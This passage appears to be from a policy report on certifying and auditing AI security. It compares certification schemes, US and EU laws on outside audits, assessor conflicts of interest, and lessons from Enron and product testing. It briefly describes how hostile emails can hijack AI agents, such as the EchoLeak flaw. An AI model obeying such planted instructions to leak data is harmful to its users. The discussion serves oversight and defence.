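The remaining assessment is for biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or recognise emotions. The class excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

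Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must resist attempts to manipulate them, including, where appropriate, data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. According to a company press release in CIO Influence (2026), suppliers therefore need adversarial tests as well as ordinary software tests. This reading is reasonable, but Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and leaves assessors to decide much of what "appropriate" means.

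Under the EU AI Act, most suppliers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance. The Act mainly requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for biometric systems whose suppliers have not followed recognised European standards, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. For a biometric system, the supplier applies to one notified body, which reviews the system's technical documents and a description of the supplier's quality management. The notified body can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the supplier's are unsatisfactory. If the result is positive, it issues a certificate valid for at most four years. It audits the supplier's quality management periodically, and the supplier has to report changes that might affect compliance.

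In October 2026 BSI could not yet issue this certificate because no government had designated it as a notified body. Its service was a pilot to help suppliers prepare. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited the German company DEKRA for the same work, but DEKRA had not announced a designation.

The EU has also postponed the deadline for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate has until August 2028. The standards are late too. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists the European standard on AI risk management as a draft open for comment until 11 November 2026. So suppliers who pay for an assessment now are preparing for requirements whose details could still change.

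An email agent or a refund assistant would normally fall outside the Act's high-risk classes, so neither would normally have a certificate under it.

### People

ISC2, the nonprofit behind the CISSP cybersecurity qualification, is developing an AI security exam. Poireault reports in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026) that ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers to take a trial version in December 2026. If the trial goes well, candidates can take the exam from the first quarter of 2027. As of December 2026, nobody holds the certificate, and it doesn't have a name yet.

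The exam covers six areas, from governance to incident response, one of which includes threats and testing. Candidates also need four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI. A current CISSP certificate can replace this whole requirement, so someone with long experience in ordinary security but none in AI could qualify by passing the exam. The new certificate will probably last three years and require continued study to renew, as ISC2's existing ones do.

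A certificate awarded for passing an exam would help a shop choose between two consultants. It would be weak evidence about the security of any system the consultant has assessed, because a person who can explain prompt injection in an exam may not be able to hijack an agent that resists common attacks.

### Which schemes include an attack?

Among these schemes, only AIUC-1 makes an attack on the AI system by an outside tester a standard condition of the certificate.

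| Scheme | What it certifies | Who assesses | Evidence | Validity | Does the assessor attack the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | Certification body | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Three years, with yearly audits | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Certification body | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Three years, with yearly audits | No |
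| SOC 2 Type II | A service company's controls over a period (a report) | Accountant | Tests and samples of controls | No expiry; customers expect a yearly report | No |
| HITRUST AI security | Controls on an AI system in use | Outside assessor; HITRUST issues | Policies, samples, the company's own test reports | One or two years | No, but checks that somebody has |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | AI security controls | Auditor for the underlying ISO or SOC 2 audit | Questionnaire, documents, scores | Follows the audit it extends | Not as a standard step |
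| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an auditor it approves | Code, settings, logs, hostile prompts | One year, with quarterly tests | Yes |
| BSI's language-model assessment | An application's performance (a report) | BSI | Tests of answer quality | Applies to the version tested | No |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | A product and its supplier's quality management | Notified body | Technical documents, test results, sometimes data and models | Up to four years | Only if it needs tests of its own |
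| ISC2's planned exam | A person's knowledge | ISC2 | Exam and work experience | Probably three years | No |

The "no" entries are not faults in themselves, because many attacks on AI systems use stolen passwords or forgotten servers, and ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 auditors look at those things. NCC Group's assessment of FIOR's gateway was also mostly about conventional security. But a buyer who sees "AI" and "security" on a certificate may assume that somebody tried to hijack the agent.

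### The baselines behind the certificates

Certifiers need a list of requirements to check against. The most specific one for AI security is the European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI based on a British code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes how the standard covers a system from design to retirement and addresses threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection. The standard is not compulsory in itself. In *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, HackerOne, which sells security testing and so stands to benefit, expected national standards bodies to adopt it by late 2026 and thought it would influence audits and purchasing.

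In early 2026 ETSI was still writing the companion document on how to assess compliance. Without it, two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same system. To check ETSI's rule on permissions, for example, one assessor might only read the refund assistant's design document, while another inspects the live account and finds permissions the document doesn't list. Because ETSI only recommends independent testing, a company could meet every mandatory requirement without letting an outsider attack its system.

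NIST's documents are guidance, and NIST certifies nobody against them. Its AI Risk Management Framework is the American framework that BSI's product certificate refers to, but BSI alone issues that certificate. In 2025 NIST published a draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and in August of that year it proposed a set of "control overlays". An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's large catalogue of security controls, adapted to a particular use. For instance, the catalogue already includes a control that limits accounts to as few privileges as possible, and an overlay for agents could specify what this means for an agent that can send email. Overlays would give certifiers more precise requirements than a general framework does.

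Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI, unrelated to the British body) is working on A5, a framework for auditing AI systems. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the office published a draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until the end of August.

### What a buyer can infer from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A law firm might want an agent to read its lawyers' email, file the messages and draft replies. The supplier might send the firm an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The firm would worry most about a hostile email that makes the agent forward a client's settlement offer to the other side.

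The firm should start with the certificate's scope. If it reads "AI development at the Dublin office", and the supplier bought the email agent from another company last spring, the certificate may not cover the agent. The firm should also check the certifier's accreditation and the certificate's expiry date.

If all this is in order, the firm can infer that the supplier has people responsible for AI risks and a routine for assessing those risks, and that outside auditors found the routine in use. Such a supplier is more likely to know whom to call when a customer reports a hijacked agent, and less likely to replace the model without considering the consequences.

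The firm can't infer from the certificate that the agent resists hostile emails. Suppose the supplier lists prompt injection as a "medium" risk and names a filter as the treatment. The auditor can confirm that the risk has an owner, the filter is running and managers discussed it in June. The auditor could confirm all of this even if an adaptive attack beat the filter nine times out of ten.

| What the firm wants to know | What the certificate reveals | What to request |
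|---|---|---|
| Does anybody manage the agent's risks? | Yes, if the agent is in scope | The scope and the latest surveillance audit |
| Can a hostile email make the agent forward documents? | Nothing | A recent report of adaptive attacks on the whole agent |
| What could a hijacked agent do? | Nothing specific | A list of its permissions, and a trial account to check them |
| Has the model changed since the last test? | Only that the supplier should have a process for changes | Dates of model changes, and a promise of notice in the contract |
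| Are stored emails safe on the supplier's servers? | Little | A SOC 2 Type II report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers those servers |

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a "statement of applicability", in which the supplier lists the controls it has adopted and justifies those it has left out. The firm would learn much more from this statement than from the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises buyers to get the supplier's audit report or certificate, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise them with the supplier.

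Microsoft is one such supplier, since its Copilot assistant can read users' email. Om_Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, announced in November 2025 that Microsoft was among the first companies to reach STAR for AI Level 2, which it combined with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Five months earlier, researchers at Aim Security had disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The attack doesn't show that the certificate was undeserved, but a customer who read only the certificate would not have learned about the flaw or the fix.

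### Should certification wait for better methods?

The best argument for certifying now is that many companies lack even the basics. BSI found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal programme for governing AI, and that 28% knew which data their AI models used. BSI sells certification, but the figures are plausible. Even without a mature science of adversarial testing, a company that has to list its AI systems, name someone responsible and test once a year will probably find problems it would otherwise have missed.

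Certifiers also cite their results, such as HITRUST's statement that organisations with its certificates reported no breach over a two-year period. This is weak support for AI certificates because the figure covers HITRUST's older assessments, and organisations that apply for a certificate may already be more careful than others. The figure also omits any breaches the organisations didn't notice.

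The argument for waiting is that assessors don't yet agree on how to test AI or who is competent to do it. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung of the testing company Vulcan says that many testers may just run public test sets or generic jailbreaks against a client's system. He thinks tests have to fit the application, its tools and its data. Leung sells such tailored tests, but the research on adaptive attacks supports him. A certificate based on generic prompts could do harm if the law firm relied on it to give its agent more permissions than it otherwise would.

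The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) considers how to vouch for the assessors of AI systems rather than the systems themselves. This matters for certificates because a certificate is worth little if the assessor is incompetent. The roadmap counted 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, though independent assessors made up a fairly small part of that market. Two months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) had called AI assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc.

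DSIT considered three options: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the organisations they work for. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* explains that process certification would check a particular method, such as a risk assessment or a bias audit. DSIT thought the market too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). It also suggested that a regulated profession might be premature, partly because AI changes so quickly that qualifications could have gaps. It chose to start by developing the profession.

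Progress since then has been steady but slow. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, with £10.5 million to develop standards and testing tools (ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*). In June it launched an AI assurance consortium with BCS, the British professional body for computing (Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026).

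techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* lists the consortium's tasks for its first year. It is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different roles need, and map the information that assessors need from their clients. The last task addresses a practical obstacle. Companies may withhold data because it is confidential, or because they don't realise that an auditor needs it, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A certification scheme for professionals would come later and probably start with AI auditors. When the consortium began, Britain had no agreed description of the skills an AI assessor should have, although companies could already buy several of the certificates in the table.

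Singapore has been less cautious than Britain, which is still writing its requirements. In May 2026 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI systems, with a launch planned by the third quarter of the year. Firms would need to be financially sound and show technical competence, assessed against published guidelines on testing applications of language models. If accredited firms still miss faults that others find, Singapore will learn which of its requirements were too weak.

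The two positions conflict less once it is clear what a certificate would cover. An auditor can already check whether the refund shop's software enforces the $200 limit, whether only authorised people can change it and whether somebody tests the assistant every year, so there is little reason to delay a certificate for those controls. For now, a dated test report that lists who attacked the model, what access they had and how long they spent would serve the shop's customers better than a certificate for how well the model resists emails that nobody has written yet.

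## Who requires outside assessment, who pays for it and who checks the assessors?

A customer can insist on a certificate before buying, but a developer that doesn't want outsiders examining its security can usually refuse. As of December 2026, no American state requires the developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit, though Illinois will from 2028. The Illinois law covers only a few very large developers, so a business like the refund shop will still have to arrange its own assessment.

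### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that, unlike similar laws in California and New York, it requires an independent audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had wanted an audit requirement in both earlier laws, but the final versions left it out.

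The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance with section 10, under which they must publish a "framework" for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

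The audit covers security because the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The act sets no minimum level of protection. If a framework requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, the auditor can check the access logs, but there is little to check if the developer writes only that it "uses appropriate access controls". An auditor could also complete the audit without trying to attack the developer's systems.

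The act is even weaker on reporting thefts. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe as the act defines it. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a developer's best model, the developer might not have to report the theft to Illinois.

Some of the conditions for auditors are strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the required technical expertise is in the "safety" of advanced models, so a firm could qualify without employing anyone who knows how intruders get into a data centre.

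The auditor also has a right to "materials", including unredacted documents, but the act doesn't mention interviews or access to live systems. Without them, an auditor could easily miss an undocumented exception, like the shop's weekend workaround. The developer can ban note-taking and copying. It also publishes the auditor's report, after redacting trade secrets and anything that could endanger its cybersecurity. It must describe and justify each type of redaction as far as it safely can. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy.

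A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Levi and colleagues. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, so publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

### Rules without a duty to hire an assessor

California is regulating assessors before it requires developers to hire any. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an assessor can become a designated "independent verification organization" and how it can lose that status. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in the assessor's own cybersecurity as grounds for suspension. Cybersecurity lapses matter because an assessor may hold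 working attacks on a developer's systems.

California's SB 813 doesn't require any developer to engage a verifier, although *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents it as the state taking the lead because the federal government won't. The law does give developers a possible reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a state-identified standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

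The other law creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. A covered audit examines controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. If the refund shop hired a tester to attack its assistant, the tester would probably not need to register unless state law required the controls being tested.

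To register, auditors describe their services, certifications and procedures. They don't take an exam, and the agency has to state publicly that it doesn't endorse them. The rules on reports are more useful to readers, because an auditor has to disclose important gaps in the evidence or access, and anything within the scope that nobody assessed. For example, the auditor would have to disclose a developer's refusal to show its cloud provider's records.

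Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". She sees the two California laws as infrastructure for requirements that will probably follow. That seems right, since a register of auditors is of little use if nobody has to hire them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and structure of California's 2025 law and New York's amended RAISE Act. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require an outsider to check whether they do what they wrote.

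The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic" risks and includes commitments on protecting model weights. Developers that sign the chapter also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception allows for the shortage of assessors, but it also reduces the pressure to end that shortage.

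The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, so a company that broke its promise to follow it would not be breaking the law. OpenAI's embedded assessments may also satisfy the accord without testing whether model weights could be stolen.

| Instrument | Outside assessment | From | Does it reach security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit of large developers | 2028 | Yes, but only against the developer's own stated practices |
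| California SB 813 | None required; assessors can apply for state designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Depends on the assessment |
| California AB 1405 | None required; certain auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Only if state law requires the security controls |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | 1 January 2027 | Developers describe their practices without an audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risks, with exceptions | August 2025, for developers that sign | Yes, through commitments on weights |
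| White House Accord | Voluntary | September 2026 | Not necessarily |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yearly audits of large developers; continuous assessment of the largest | A year after enactment, or after the first suitable licence | Yes, including reports of every weight theft |

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The most ambitious American proposal is a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors.

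The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers of requirements for AI developers. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce.

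The licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's framework is adequate, which a compliance auditor doesn't have to do. Suppose a framework lets a single administrator copy the weights. The Illinois auditor could truthfully report that the developer follows it, but a licensed verifier who did the job properly would report that an attacker could get the whole model by bribing one employee.

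Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far. He likes that it relies on the verifiers' judgement rather than writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. The bill's weak point is that verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is how the bill defines an acceptable level of risk. A security specialist can estimate how hard a model would be to steal, but has no special competence to weigh that risk against the medical discoveries the model might bring.

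The reporting rules are better than those in Illinois. A verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. A verifier that concluded that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding would have seven days to say so. Officials could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's results. The government would have access to the unredacted report and could review any redaction in the public version that it considered too broad.

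### Government testers

Governments also test models themselves. Taxpayers fund CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, so neither risks losing a client. But both need the developers' consent. CAISI's testing framework, published in August 2026, is voluntary. AISI is a research body, not a regulator, and has no legal power to demand a model from an American company.

AISI has already lost access to American models once, and later regained it. Developers release new versions so often that even a short interruption could leave one untested. A government tester whose access depends on developers' consent also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. AISI still publishes critical findings, including an account of its own failures, but it can't report on a model it never received.

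### How money and access can influence a finding

Few assessors would sign a report they knew to be false. Whoever is paying them is more likely to influence decisions that readers of the report don't see, such as whether to spend another day on a promising attack or whether to grade a fault as serious or moderate.

The developer usually chooses the assessor. Suppose one firm asks for four weeks and the source code, while another asks for two weeks and an ordinary account. The developer may pick the second for an innocent reason, such as its price. But if most developers choose this way, the thorough firm will lose business until it offers less thorough tests. The Illinois law forbids payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a different auditor next year.

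Repeat business adds to the pressure on assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on one company. A firm that earned $800,000 of its $2 million revenue from one developer would lose 40% of its income if that developer left, and its staff would know this without being told.

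Shareholdings are a particular problem in AI, because many people who know how to test advanced models used to work for a developer. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares until some time after they leave. A tester who still holds shares could lose money by publishing a damaging finding. The Illinois ban covers financial interests between the developer and the "third party" it hires, but the act explicitly requires the individuals who do the audit only to disclose their conflicts.

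Assessors also move to jobs with developers, and a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The version that CalMatters gives as enacted bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part, so they could start negotiating the day after they finish.

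Refusing money removes only some of these problems. METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations, and it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face breach. But it has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers before, and OpenAI decided how long the investigators could stay. There is no sign that this softened the report, but an unpaid assessor that wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

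Donors can also influence findings. A foundation that gives money because it fears AI may be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones, which would bias an assessor in the opposite direction from a developer's fees. Koivula and Tlaie raise the more practical objection that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to pay for all the assessments governments now want.

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, the contact for the breach investigators. He and the company have disagreed publicly about its assessment programme, but that doesn't show why he lost his job. Even if the dismissals were unrelated to the investigation, colleagues who don't know the reason may tell the next assessors less.

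State laws offer some protection to employees who disclose problems at AI developers. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against staff who deal with the risk of serious incidents when they report violations of the state's act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that act, whereas in California a covered employee can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. These protections apply only to disclosures the law recognises, and they don't clearly cover an engineer who informally tells an assessor that a monitor was off for a week.

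### What Enron's auditor teaches

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for more than a century, and the most famous failure of this arrangement is Arthur Andersen's. In 2000 the firm earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services, much of it consulting. Enron was hiding debts and inflating its profits, and Koivula and Tlaie conclude that Andersen ignored the signs because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Thousands of people lost jobs and pensions when Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

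The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed who hires a listed company's auditor and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Most of the Act's rules have some counterpart in AI, though often a weaker one.

| Problem | Rule for auditors of listed companies | Nearest rule for AI assessors | Does the rule suit security work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers choose who checks them | Independent directors hire the auditor | Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the company agreed the terms | Yes |
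| The auditor sells other services to the client | The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting | AB 1405 bars auditors from judging their own work | Partly, because testers often help with repairs |
| The auditor becomes too comfortable | The lead partner changes every five years | None in the Illinois or California laws | Yes, at the cost of relearning the system |
| The auditor hopes for a job | A year's gap before certain senior posts | AB 1405 bars job talks during the audit | Yes, but few people have the skills |
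| Nobody checks the auditor | The PCAOB inspects audits | Licences under the FRONTIER Act, if it passes | Yes, if inspectors can repeat the tests |

The consulting rule needs the most adaptation. A security firm that builds the refund assistant's filter shouldn't certify it, just as an accountant who designs a company's bookkeeping shouldn't audit it. But a good security tester explains how a fault works, suggests a repair and attacks the repaired system, as AISI did with OpenAI's safeguards. Treating every suggestion as consulting would make the tests less useful. AB 1405 avoids this by requiring auditors to suggest remedies where appropriate, while barring them from auditing anything they materially designed or operated.

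Unlike Andersen's bad audit of Enron, a bad AI security assessment may never be discovered. Enron eventually lacked the money shown in its accounts, so everyone could see that Andersen had been wrong. But if nobody attacks the refund assistant, or if a thief copies a developer's weights without leaving a trace, a careless security assessor keeps the same clean record as a careful one. Concern for its reputation didn't keep Andersen honest, and it is even less likely to keep an AI security assessor honest, because customers rarely learn whether the assessor was right.

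Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and mostly examine a period that has ended, while a security assessor has to judge what an attacker could do next month, with methods that may not exist yet. An inspector can often tell from an auditor's working papers whether the evidence supports the figures. But to check a security test that found nothing, the inspector might need to send in a second team or plant faults for the assessor to find.

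### Resident examiners and the problem of six people

Anthropic also draws on finance when it compares METR's team to resident bank examiners. Banks pay for this supervision, just as companies pay their auditors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees it charges them. But the regulator sets the fees and picks the examiners, who have a legal right to see the bank's records. The bank can't dismiss them. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but it works inside the company at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the examiners' powers.

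Presence and legal access may not be enough to get problems fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the use of the model. METR can't report such a risk to anyone with comparable power.

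Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a leading developer. He is right if "audit" means giving an opinion on the whole company, but no auditor examines everything. Accountants sample transactions and concentrate on the accounts where a mistake would matter most. Six people with wide access could properly test whether a few hundred agent runs triggered the alarms they should have, or whether staff followed the approval rule for copying weights last quarter.

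But that reply limits what the six can conclude, because a developer may not have a complete list of its agents to sample from. The Illinois auditor will have to provide a "detailed assessment" of a developer's internal controls every year, which is a much bigger task than answering one question. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work. This would help a small organisation that understands models but has nobody who can break into a network.

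### Which remedies would help?

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. A nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

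The fund would break the direct link between a finding and the assessor's next contract. But developers could still influence the fund if membership were voluntary, because the biggest contributor could threaten to leave. Compulsory contributions would remove that threat, but they would require a law. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies to be assessed, to convene the fund and provide its first money.

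A regulator could also assign the assessors. Some of the best evidence for doing so comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that a second team might repeat the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits.

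The experiment changed several things, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Measuring smoke from a chimney a second time is also much easier than repeating an adaptive attack. Random assignment works only with a supply of interchangeable assessors, which AI doesn't have, because a team that knows biological misuse can't replace one that knows data centres. For now, a regulator might do better to approve the developer's choice of assessor than to assign one at random.

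Disclosure costs less and could start at once. An assessor can publish what share of its income comes from each developer, which staff hold shares and whether the developer rejected any other candidates. SB 813 partly does this by requiring designated verifiers to report changes in funding that affect their independence. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't make the tester spend longer on the attack, whereas a cooling-off period affects the tester directly. Twelve months may be a long time to keep a specialist out of a small job market, but people who led an audit could accept it as a condition of the work, especially if the assessor paid them for part of the wait.

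Rotating assessors weakens security assessment, because a new team would spend its first weeks learning how the system fits together and might miss problems the old team had just begun to suspect. Changing the lead assessor every few years while keeping some of the staff, as financial auditors do, would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole firm.

Legal protection for good-faith testing would help testers whom no developer has chosen or paid. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. But companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and many forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. If companies promised not to sue or ban responsible testers, outsiders could contradict a flattering official report. They would mostly have black-box access, so they could show that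 a jailbreak works but not that somebody has copied the weights.

The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few organisations might risk assessing a company whose failure could cost billions. But victims could not sue a verifier that was merely careless, so almost all the pressure to be careful would have to come from licensing.

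A U.S. House of Representatives draft would require officials to revoke that licence if models the verifier had approved proved too dangerous. The verifier could keep it by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This encourages careful work, but it also encourages verifiers to recommend every measure they can think of, because recommending too many would not put their licence at risk. Herley's argument that security advice only accumulates applies here, and a developer with 200 recommendations may not know which five matter.

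Withdrawing a licence is also harder when few others hold one. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and removing another would have left many large companies with hardly any choice. AI could reach that point much sooner. If only three organisations could assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would force the other two to take on its clients at short notice. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand. Illinois does not require such a report or license auditors, and the developers its law covers will need their first auditors in 2028.

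## Which lessons from other product-safety regimes carry over?

Illinois developers must hire auditors from 2028, and those auditors can learn from people who already inspect dangerous products. Boiler inspectors, aircraft regulators and the laboratories that test payment terminals all assess products they did not build, and the manufacturer often pays them. How informative their certificates are depends on a few conditions, and AI meets some far better than others.

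### When is a certificate informative?

People who buy a certified toaster rarely read the test report, and they rarely need to. A laboratory that tested a handful of toasters can vouch for millions of others because five conditions hold:

1. The product stays as tested. The toaster in the kitchen has the same design as the ones in the laboratory, and it will still have that design next year.
2. Testers know how it can fail. A toaster can give someone a shock, start a fire or burn a hand, and not much else.
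3. The tests resemble use. The laboratory makes toast, including with the bread jammed.
4. People notice failures and can trace them. After a fire, an investigator can find the toaster and the maker can find the faulty batch.
5. Nobody is trying to make it fail.

The other four conditions partly depend on the fifth. An attacker looks for kinds of failure the testers didn't list and uses they didn't try, and may alter the product beforehand and hide the damage afterwards. The rarity of a failure is also no longer reassuring, because an attacker who finds a rare weakness can use it every time.

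### Boilers and electrical appliances

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. Koivula and Tlaie write that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which include TÜV SÜD. Because the association also insured boilers, it had to pay when its own inspector missed a crack.

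The American equivalent also began with insurers' support. Electric lighting was new and causing fires when the engineer William Merrill opened a testing laboratory in Chicago in 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL ("underwriter" is another word for insurer). Brundage and colleagues, one of whom works for UL Solutions, report that the UL mark now appears on 22 billion products a year.

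UL and similar laboratories carry out type tests, in which a few samples represent a whole design. A toaster maker, for example, sends samples and a list of parts. The laboratory applies a voltage far above the mains supply to check the insulation, tugs the cord, measures how hot the casing gets, and runs the toaster with the bread stuck to see whether anything catches fire. If the samples pass, the maker can put the laboratory's mark on every toaster of that design. Inspectors later visit the factory and compare the toasters on the production line with the laboratory's record, so a maker who switches to a cheaper part risks losing the mark.

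These tests cover clumsy use but not deliberate attacks. The laboratory pulls on a toaster's cord about as hard as a careless person might, but nobody checks what happens if someone cuts it on purpose. This is sensible for toasters because few people try to sabotage them.

In the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, suppliers deliberately beat a test for protein. Laboratories estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen. Suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, so that it seemed to have enough protein. Thousands of babies went to hospital. The tests had measured nitrogen correctly, so repeating them on more samples would not have revealed the fraud. Brundage and colleagues conclude that food needs checks at several stages, by people with different methods and incentives. The refund assistant's filters need the same kind of checks.

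There is a good case for giving AI assessors a role like that of boiler inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie want trusted inspection bodies to exist before the first disaster, and several of the 2026 incidents had causes that a competent inspector could have found. In two of them, a test environment that was supposed to be offline was connected to the internet, a fault about as easy to find as a stuck safety valve on a boiler.

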